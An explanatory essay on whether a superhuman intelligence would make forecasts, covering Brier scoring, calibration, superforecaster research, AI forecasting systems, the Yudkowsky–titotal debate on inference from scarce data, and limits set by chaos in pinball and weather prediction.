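# Would a superhuman intelligence make predictions, and what would it think of human forecasts?

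## What a forecast is and how its error is measured

Forecasting means putting a probability, or a range of values, on something the forecaster does not yet know, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, who will win an election, or how far prices will rise in a year. Some people do it for a living, with uneven success, and in the last few years AI systems have started doing it too. A superhuman intelligence would be an agent that reasoned better than the best humans in nearly every field. The questions here are whether it would make forecasts and what it would think of human ones.

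No superhuman intelligence exists to observe, so claims about whether one would make predictions, or what it would think of human forecasts, have to rest on theorems about prediction, extrapolation from existing forecasters, or conjecture. It matters a good deal which of these supports a given claim.

A superhuman intelligence need not know everything. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could analyse all those data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. The demon has both complete data and unlimited computing power. A superhuman intelligence would by definition analyse data far better than people do, but that would not give it complete data. It would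 still have to make measurements and infer whatever it had not observed. Laplace thought that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined, and the same may well be true of a mind that merely reasons better than ours.

### Forecasts, prophecies and unstated expectations

A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance states a probability without predicting whether it will rain, and many listeners are unsure what the number means. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, recounts a survey in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and many in Amsterdam thought the number described how much rain would fall. Meteorologists usually mean that, in three out of ten cases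 with weather like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day.

A forecast can be about something that is already settled, as long as the forecaster does not know the answer, as Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. After American troops killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama told an interviewer that the raid had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was there. Whether he was there was already a fact when Obama gave the order, but the people deciding did not know it.

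Most expectations never become forecasts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) gives the example of someone who eats a sandwich because it tasted good last time. That choice rests on an implicit prediction, but nobody attaches a number to it, and it can't be scored like a forecast. So an agent can depend on predictions all day without ever issuing a forecast.

### The Brier score

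The usual measure of forecast error, the Brier score, comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters had learned to game the scoring systems of the day and sometimes forecast something other than what they expected. He proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of these squares over all the questions, and lower is better.

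A forecaster who says 70% pays (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. One who says 50% pays 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for somebody who knows nothing and admits it. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his original figures are twice as large as those on the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1.)

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states some other number *f*. The score she should expect is

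*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so she expects her best score from stating exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. At 100% she expects 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the same whatever she forecasts, and whether a better reasoner could shrink it is a separate question.

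### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two different abilities. One is calibration, or how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 events to which she gives a 60% chance will happen.

A forecaster can easily be calibrated but useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster ignores the sky and says 50% every evening. Another studies the charts and says 80% on half of the evenings and 20% on the rest, and it rains after 80% and 20% of those forecasts respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.16. The whole difference comes from discrimination, which is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Dawid gives the extreme case of a forecaster with a crystal ball, who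 says 0% or 100% each evening and is always right, so she is also calibrated and scores 0.

Statisticians often call discrimination "resolution". According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), the way to make a forecast accurate is to reduce systematic mistakes and raise resolution together. In practice, one forecast can be better calibrated than another yet have lower resolution. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of matches in Italy's top football league with the betting market's closing prices. The model's probabilities were very nearly calibrated and the market's were slightly too cautious, but the market forecast the results better because it separated the matches more sharply. A third forecast, which merely repeated how often each result occurs, was also close to perfectly calibrated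 but gave almost no information about how any particular match would go.

That overall frequency is the base rate, and a forecaster who cannot tell one case from another does best to forecast it every time. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. This comparison slightly understates the forecasters' skill, because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on three of the ten occasions. If a long-run record had suggested 20%, forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

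One difficulty with base rates is that any event has several. Dawid asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail his statistics exam. One can count how often Karl fails his other exams, or how often other students fail statistics. Both frequencies are valid, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything one might know about Karl and the exam. Somebody has to choose which cases count as similar, and there is no formula for doing so.

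### Why a single result proves so little

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance may be right even if it happens, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it is some evidence about other forecasts. A rival who said 60% gave the event twice the probability, so the rival's standing should rise relative to hers. It should not rise by much, because a factor of two is weak evidence and often arises by chance. American troops did find bin Laden, but that is very little evidence about whether 55% was a better forecast than 40% or 80%.

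Dawid discusses a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals, the share of wins should fall between about 74% and 76%. Over 100 deals, the range is about 66% to 82%, and on a single deal the share is either 0 or 100%. Forecasters' results vary by chance in the same way. If somebody answers 100 unrelated questions with 30%, and 30% is the right probability every time, the number of events that happen can still be anywhere from about 21 to 39. A hundred questions can expose a bad forecaster, but they are an unreliable way to rank two good ones.

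A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. In a place where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every day will score about 0.01. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% will score 0.25. A score of 0.05 would therefore be poor in the first place and excellent in the second. The fair comparison is between forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time, and it helps to know what the base rate alone would have scored.

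### Superforecasters, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Superforecasters are people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose tournaments used questions with a deadline and a checkable outcome, such as whether a given country would enter a recession within a year. About 215 of the 14,300 participants (1.5%) reached this level. Pilditch reports that they averaged an individual Brier score of 0.166, against 0.259 for ordinary participants, which is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to every question. Combining many people's answers improved the scores to 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary participants. Pilditch cautions that it is hard to infer what superforecasters do differently, because they are defined only by their results and come from a group of volunteers. Pilditch also cautions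 that tournament questions are much tidier than the problems governments and firms face.

Differences in question difficulty also complicate comparisons of superforecasters' scores. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 200 questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the superforecasters' combined score as 0.096. That looks far better than 0.146, but it doesn't show that superforecasters have improved, because the questions were different. Karger and colleagues also score unresolved questions from forecasting platforms provisionally against the crowd's latest probability. This tends to lower the score, because a sensible forecast is usually closer to the crowd's probability than to 0 or 1.

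In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 62 cents, observers read the price as a 62% probability. Polymarket uses real money, and Manifold Markets uses play money. Metaculus is often listed with them, but its users submit probabilities, which the site combines, instead of trading contracts. Karger and colleagues preferred heavily traded questions because thinly traded ones tended to be of lower quality. Lee and colleagues mention that Polymarket won recognition for forecasting the 2024 US presidential election more accurately than expert analysts did. But one election is nearly a single outcome and should be given about as much weight as one.

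An AI forecaster is a language model that produces forecasts, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure. In the design that Lee and colleagues describe, the model writes search queries about the question, retrieves and ranks news articles, and reasons about them to reach a probability. Many developers run several prompts or several models and combine the answers. Testing such a system on past events is unreliable because the outcome may be in the model's training data, or the search may return an article from after the event. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Lee and colleagues also explain that a "superforecaster-level" AI would be as good as the best people or groups of people, not a perfect predictor. Even those people and groups have error scores well above zero.

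### Ignorance, chance and what the forecaster has seen

Writers on probability commonly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. A doctor who has not yet read a test result has epistemic uncertainty about it, while a gambler about to roll a die faces aleatory uncertainty. The distinction is useful, but the boundary between them is not fixed.

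Laplace gave an example with three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. The probability that a ball from urn C is black depends on what a person knows, even though the urns stay the same. It is one third for someone who knows only this much, one half for someone who has also learned that urn A is white, and one for someone who knows that A and B are both white.

Höltgen argues that people assign equal odds to the faces of a die because they leave out nearly every detail of the throw and so cannot predict it any better, not because the chance belongs to the die. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. What was pure chance to the other players was partly ignorance that Thorp and Shannon had found a way to reduce. Whether any chance would remain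 for an observer who had seen everything is a question for physics, but forecasters can work without settling it. Dawid notes that a probability of 40% makes sense even in a fully deterministic world, provided the forecaster lacks the details that determine the outcome.

A forecaster's information set is everything she has observed when she makes a forecast. If it rains on every odd day and never on even days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over the year but not on the odd days alone, when it always rains. She had observed the past weather but did not use it. Dawid therefore asks for calibration on every subset of days that could be selected using the forecaster's own information, such as the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He proves that if two forecasters share an information set and both pass all such tests, their probabilities must become practically the same in the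 long run. The theorem does not determine the right probability for any particular day, and no method can guarantee passing the tests whatever the weather does.

Suppose one of the two forecasters sees temperature and wind as well as past rain, the other sees only past rain, and each passes the tests for the information she has. On days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the other may say 10% on some and 90% on others, but her forecasts for those days will average 40% in the long run. A mind that observed more than people do could therefore find a human forecast of 40% correct as an average and still disagree with it almost every day.

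Laplace remarked that two people can also reach different results from the same data, especially on complicated questions. If their differences persist over a long series of forecasts, the theorem implies that at least one of them is misusing the data or ignoring some of it. A superhuman intelligence would by definition have an advantage here, because it might make much better use of the data even if it had no more than people do.

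## Which parts of forecast error greater intelligence can remove

The formula for a forecaster's expected score, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², took *p* to be her own belief, but she may have misread her evidence. So let *p* instead be the probability that a perfect reasoner with the same information set would give the event, and let *f* be what she actually says. Among all the cases in which she has observed the same things, the event happens with frequency *p*, so the formula still holds. Writing *Y* for the outcome (1 or 0) and averaging over everything she might have observed gives her expected Brier score:

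E[(*f* − *Y*)²] = E[(*f* − *p*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The first term is the error caused by bad reasoning, and perfect reasoning reduces it to zero. The second is the irreducible error, which only more information can reduce. This is a theorem, so it applies to a superhuman intelligence as much as to a weather forecaster.

Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and an event has a 90% chance of happening if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A perfect reasoner who doesn't know whether the fact is true forecasts 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If she knew, her expected score would be 0.09. An overly cautious reasoner who knows this, but forecasts only 70% or 30%, has an expected score of 0.13. The knowledge therefore improves the perfect reasoner's expected score by 0.16, four times the 0.04 that the cautious reasoner would gain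 by correcting her forecasts. Even if the cautious reasoner forecast only 51% or 49%, her expected score would be better than that of the perfect reasoner who lacked the knowledge.

Averaged over all the news a forecaster might hear, further information cannot increase the irreducible error, though it can make her less sure on a given occasion. For example, if she correctly gives an event a 90% chance and then hears news that lowers the correct probability to 50%, she expects a worse score than before.

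On some questions, better reasoning could remove all of the error. A person asked whether a 300-digit number is prime may have to guess, but the answer depends only on the number, and a computer can find it quickly. By contrast, most questions about next year involve some error that better reasoning cannot remove.

### Bias, information and noise

The two terms are hard to measure for real forecasters, because nobody knows what a perfect reasoner would have said about, for example, Serbia's chances of becoming a candidate for EU membership in 2011. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimates something close to the two terms by comparing groups of forecasters over many questions.

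They explain information, bias and noise with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster has to give the probability that both come up heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of about 0.19. If she has information about the first toss, she says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and her score improves to 0.125. She is biased if she sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time. She then says 36% every time and scores 0.20. Her forecasts are noisy if she sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. She then says 50% half the time and 0% the other half, as the informed forecaster does, but her changes of mind have nothing to do with the outcome, and she scores 0.25.

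In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it, past and future, is positive. Each forecaster picks up some of these signals, along with some irrelevant ones, and arrives at her own total. Bias is how far these totals are off on average. Information is how closely they move with the true total, on a scale where 1 means omniscience, and noise is the remaining variation.

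Satopää and colleagues applied this to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015, mostly those made 30 days before the answer was known. Superforecasters scored 0.08 on these questions, ordinary teams with training in probability scored 0.14, and untrained individuals scored 0.19. The table shows how much each way of reducing error contributed to the superforecasters' lower expected score, as a share of the comparison group's expected score.

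| Source of the advantage | Over trained teams | Over untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| Less bias | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| More information | 6.4% | 8.1% |

In both comparisons, about half of the advantage comes from less noise and under a fifth from more information. The percentages are relative to the comparison group's score as predicted by the model, not its actual score, so they do not add up to the actual improvement. The evidence on bias is weaker than the table suggests, because the estimated probability that superforecasters were less biased than the trained teams is only 73%. The corresponding probabilities for less noise and more information are practically 100%.

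These figures suggest that superforecasters owed their accuracy more to consistency than to the insight emphasised in earlier accounts, which described them catching clues that others missed. Training also seems to have helped mainly by making forecasts more consistent, although the project's designers intended it to cure biases such as neglecting base rates. Among people working alone, training lowered the expected score by 6.2% through reduced noise, by 0.8% through reduced bias, and not at all through added information.

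I don't think the three parts correspond neatly to the two terms of the identity. Bias and noise both belong to reasoning error. But the model's "information" covers the signals that forecasters use, so a forecaster scores low on it either because she never saw the relevant news or because she saw it and didn't grasp its importance. A better reasoner could fix the second problem. The model's "noise" includes overconfidence, which many psychologists would call a bias, and Satopää and colleagues accept that it could also include systematic errors that the model leaves out.

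Still, if noise is this large a part of human error, much of the improvement on ordinary human forecasting doesn't require great intelligence. When many people answer the same question, their random errors partly cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Noise cannot fall below zero, so a superhuman intelligence could not keep improving on superforecasters by reducing noise, which is how they came to outperform everyone else.

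### What good human forecasters have in common

The tournament also offers some direct evidence on whether more intelligent people forecast better. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more open-minded, to know more about politics, and to score higher on tests of both "crystallised" intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge, and "fluid" intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues) reports that the project used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns.

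Effort also mattered. The best forecasters in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* saw forecasting as a skill that needed deliberate practice and followed the news constantly.

These are correlations, and intelligent people may have enjoyed the tournament more and worked harder at it. The participants were also more intelligent than the general population, so the link with intelligence probably looks weaker than it would in a random sample. We can't infer from either point what happens beyond the human range.

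The evidence on training and teamwork is stronger because the researchers assigned people at random to training and teams. In the comparisons that Satopää and colleagues report, training improved individuals' scores from 0.21 to 0.19. Putting trained people into teams, where they could see and dispute each other's forecasts, improved scores further, to 0.14. Teamwork therefore improved scores more than training did, without making anyone more intelligent.

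### How intelligence adds information

The identity holds for a fixed information set, but people choose much of what they look at, and clever people choose better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) describes how the superforecaster Bill Flack estimated whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack started by asking what would have to be true for a positive result, whereas many people would have started with whether Israel had poisoned Arafat. Polonium decays quickly and Arafat had been dead for years, so Flack read about polonium testing until he was satisfied that scientists could still detect it. He also saw that Palestinian rivals might have poisoned Arafat, or that somebody might have contaminated the body after his death, and each of these possibilities made a positive result more likely.

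Anyone could read the report on polonium. Flack reasoned that it mattered, and reading it reduced his irreducible error on the question. In the example of the hidden fact, this is like working out that such a fact must exist and then looking it up.

Sotala thinks an AI could take this much further by investigating many such sub-questions at once and sharing the results among them. Human teams do something similar, but their members must each read much of the same material and can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read. Current AI forecasters already have some of this advantage. They read far more widely and quickly than people, as the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026, and one company gives its system paywalled datasets. People can still go and find things out in the physical world, which may matter a lot when nobody has written down the crucial fact.

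Better theories also make old observations more useful. Weather forecasters relied largely on guesswork until they learned from modern meteorology which measurements to take and what those measurements meant. Researchers also found that men who "liked" a Facebook page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual, which no human expert would have guessed. Missing a pattern in data you already have is strictly a reasoning error, so a smarter forecaster can seem to know more when she has only used the same data properly.

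### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of superintelligent AI, took an extreme position on how much intelligence could infer from limited data in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code that sends one bit a second to an Earth whose average IQ is 140. They stop after about six weeks, having sent some four million bits. People spend the next ten years studying the message, and when more of it arrives they work out that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Eventually they understand the aliens who sent it far better than the aliens understand them. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that humans, including Einstein, come nowhere near to making full use of their data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it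 would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred from data. One bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and data provide no information about things they are uncorrelated with. But he argues that a limit may be far above anything people have achieved. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates on all of them at once. It would take unlimited computing power, and he says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

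titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023. He grants that the first few frames would reveal a great deal. Two might show that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might show that they accelerate. But after that each frame adds less and less, and most of what it shows is a repeat.

A webcam would also show two apples falling side by side with no sign that they attract each other. Newton's theory says that they do, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain their fall by gravity, the viewer would have to suppose that an enormous mass lay outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Cavendish needed a ball weighing about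 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of a solar eclipse to tell Newton's theory from Einstein's.

titotal illustrates his article with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains no theory of gravity of either kind, so any viewer who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world the pictures came from.

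Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. I think that is a fair reading, and it makes the claim more plausible. A mind that knew the relevant mathematics well might find general relativity as natural as Newton's theory, and the two fit the apple equally well. Even the spaceship supports the claim, because Einstein started from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as an example of a discovery made with scarce data, and argues that the AI models of the time could not make that kind of leap. If so, that is a weakness of those models, not of intelligence in general.

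But having a hypothesis in mind is not enough to forecast well with it. Newtonian gravity, general relativity and the simple rule that things near the ground accelerate downwards at a constant rate all give the same forecast for the apple's next position. A superintelligence could learn that rule from very few frames and predict the rest of the fall almost perfectly. Where the theories disagree, as they do about Mercury, it would have to spread its probability over those it had not ruled out, and studying the apple more closely would not help. So Yudkowsky is probably right that people waste a great deal of their data, and titotal is right that some questions need data of a different kind. As titotal also says, a real superintelligence would have much more data than three frames, including the results of all the experiments that people have already done.

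### Is prediction subject to diminishing returns?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns the limits on reasoning into an argument against the idea that an AI could make itself superintelligent very quickly. He lists four ways in which an agent could become better at prediction:

- It could calculate more accurately how its evidence should change its beliefs, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
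- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but by definition these are what it believed before seeing any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could get better data. Benthall sees no upper limit here, but the agent has to interact with the world to get them, and it cannot do that just by rewriting itself.

Roughly, the first three reduce reasoning error and the fourth reduces irreducible error. The argument shows that there is a ceiling, but not how close we are to it. A person who multiplies large numbers in her head can't do better than the right answer either, but a pocket calculator still does much better than she does. The point about prior beliefs is also weaker in practice than in theory. A forecaster's starting odds for an election come mostly from earlier elections, so she can improve them by studying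 those elections more carefully.

Collecting data need not be slow, either. Sotala points out that chess players learn a lot by going through old games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and checking it. An AI could do the same with the enormous record of human behaviour already online, and get feedback on its predictions without waiting for new events. Some fields, such as physics, would probably still need new experiments.

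The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, gives another argument for a low limit on what intelligence can predict. Small uncertainties build up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, most clearly in chaotic physical systems. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein made a similar point about human affairs. They argued that experts can develop good intuitions only where the available cues are reliably linked to what happens next and the experts quickly learn whether they were right. Firefighting has such links, but long-range political forecasting has practically none. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

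Sotala argues that what can be predicted depends partly on who is predicting, as the history of weather forecasting shows. People can follow only about three causal factors through about six steps in their heads, probably because their working memory is limited, and a machine could follow many more. The human brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy. It would be odd if those constraints happened to stop human intelligence exactly where more of it would no longer be useful.

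This persuades me not to assume that the limit on forecasting is just above human ability, but it gives little indication of how much higher the limit is. Sotala's evidence about people doesn't settle that either, because it measures achievements such as patents, not the accuracy of forecasts. He cites a long-running study of gifted children in which those with higher scores achieved more, even within the top 1% of ability. About 4% of the lowest quarter of that group had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter and 19% of a more select group, the top one in 10,000.

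He also notes that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants looking 100 days ahead, though they probably did not consider vastly more factors. He infers that modestly larger mental models might greatly improve prediction. The later finding that about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise weakens that inference, because they may have made fewer random errors without having much richer mental models.

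### Going from 99% to 99.9%

Even if a superhuman intelligence could keep getting more accurate, the improvements might stop being worth much. Suppose it earns $100 whenever it picks the right one of two options. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy earns it another $9 per choice on average. Going from 99% to 99.9% earns it another 90 cents, and the next step earns it 9 cents. Each step removes 90% of the remaining mistakes and may be as hard as the last, but adds only a tenth as much.

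The picture changes when many predictions all have to be right. An agent that carries out a long plan, with no chance to correct itself on the way, needs every step to go as expected. If the errors at different steps are independent, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Longest plan with a 90% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 10 steps |
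| 99.9% | 90% | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1,053 steps |

If an agent can't correct its mistakes, each extra nine of accuracy per step (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) lets it plan about ten times as far ahead. The returns to accuracy therefore don't diminish for an agent that wants longer plans, though they do for one that only ever needs ten steps. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes needs much less accuracy at each step, which is how people manage to finish long projects.

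Rare disasters are another case where the last step matters. If a flood would cost 10 million dollars, the fair price of a year's insurance is 100,000 dollars when the chance of a flood is 1% and 10,000 dollars when it is 0.1%. An insurer who mistakes a 0.1% chance for 1% will charge ten times too much and lose its customers, while one who makes the opposite mistake will charge far too little and may go bankrupt. But either mistake adds less than 0.0001 to the insurer's expected Brier score, so a forecasting tournament would hardly ever reveal it.

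Better reasoning will not always raise a forecaster's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. If the available information supports only 99% confidence, about ten in every thousand such predictions will fail, and a forecaster who says 99.9% is overconfident. To do better, she needs more information about the cases so that she can identify the ten that will fail.

For most purposes, improving a forecast that is already almost certain matters less than improving one that is close to a guess. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella will do the same thing at a 99% chance of rain as at 99.9%. Even the best forecasters are close to guessing on far more questions than they are almost certain about. Moving one of those guesses from 50% to 90% improves the expected Brier score by 0.16, while moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves it by about 0.009. An agent could therefore gain less and less on questions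 it had nearly mastered and still benefit a great deal from greater intelligence, as long as it kept becoming able to forecast new ones.

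## How physical chaos limits prediction

More information reduces a forecaster's irreducible error, but in chaotic physical systems even a huge amount reduces it very little. In these systems, two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different outcomes, even when the laws leave nothing to chance. Laplace's demon could predict them because it knew every position exactly, but an agent that had to measure positions would struggle, however well it reasoned.

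### Why better measurement buys so little time

Suppose a forecaster knows the laws of a chaotic system perfectly and never miscalculates, but her measurement of its starting state is off by a small amount *δ*. The gap between her forecast and what happens then grows like a debt at compound interest. After a time *t* it is roughly

*δ* · exp(*λt*),

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow in that system, which mathematicians call its Lyapunov exponent. If she can tolerate an error of size *Δ*, her forecasts stay useful until *δ* · exp(*λT*) = *Δ*. Solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon:

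*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the one she starts with, her horizon is about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to 20 days, and reaching 30 would take another thousandfold improvement. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments, but thinking harder about the same measurements would not lower *λ*, the rate at which errors grow.

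The formula describes an average, and it holds only while the error is small. Errors grow faster from some starting states than from others, and they level off once the forecast is no better than a state picked at random.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A pinball bounces between three round disks at the top of a board, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm.

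A ball that strikes a disk at a distance *b* from dead centre meets a surface tilted by an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. If the ball is off course by *db*, the tilt it meets differs by *dθ* = *db*/(*R* cos *θ*). Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by 2*dθ*. After crossing the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*L* *dθ*. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, that is at least (2*L*/*R*) *db*, or five times the original error.

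After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk may miss it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces, and would need to be a million times more precise to follow it for 12.

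The board in this example is flat and frictionless, the disks are perfectly round, and the ball never loses speed. The player also knows the ball's starting speed and direction exactly, which makes her predictions better than a real player's would be. Heninger argues that a real machine must be harder to predict. This is true of the disks but not of the whole board, because a ramp or a flipper can bring different paths back together and shrink the error.

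Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone could place the ball, but for a pinball the limit is far smaller than the width of an atom, the figure he gives. The more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity can be. The product of the two uncertainties must be at least *ħ*/2*m*, where *m* is the object's mass. For an 80-gram ball, that is about 7 × 10⁻³⁴ square metres per second. If the ball moves at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves it off course by about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk. Quantum uncertainty alone would therefore take about 22 bounces to reach the size of a disk, not 12, though heat and rough surfaces would spoil the forecast of a real machine sooner. A ten-millionfold improvement in precision thus gives the player only ten more bounces. Beyond about 22 bounces, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities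 for where the ball will be.

She would also have to know about everything near the board. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, recounts a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of people standing beside an ideal billiard table makes the balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions. For the molecules in a box of gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has the same effect after about fifty collisions.

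### Is there a fixed limit to weather forecasting?

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasting has a time limit that better measurements cannot remove. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and the small ones change fastest. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast of the larger one around it, and so on up to the scale of continents. Measuring finer detail therefore extends the forecast by less and less. If the first improvement added eight days, the next four, the next two and so on, the total would never exceed 16 days, even with almost perfect measurements. If errors instead grew at a single rate, better instruments, however expensive, could always extend the forecast further.

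*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes how meteorologists now think small errors come to spoil a whole forecast. Tiny errors grow extremely fast inside storms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the forecast bear no relation to the real ones. Waves in the air then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks they have changed even the largest weather patterns. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this process, not for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state. In today's forecasts, the starting errors are large enough to spoil the largest patterns directly. They would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect became the main obstacle.

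The two-week figure is an estimate from models rather than a proven limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from that rate. In later simulations that represent storms in more detail, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

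Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. These adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases tuned over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

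Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. They could not have used them to forecast, because finding them requires data on the weather being predicted. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, so they may have corrected real mistakes, but they may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This is partly because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two snapshots of the atmosphere that GraphCast starts from.

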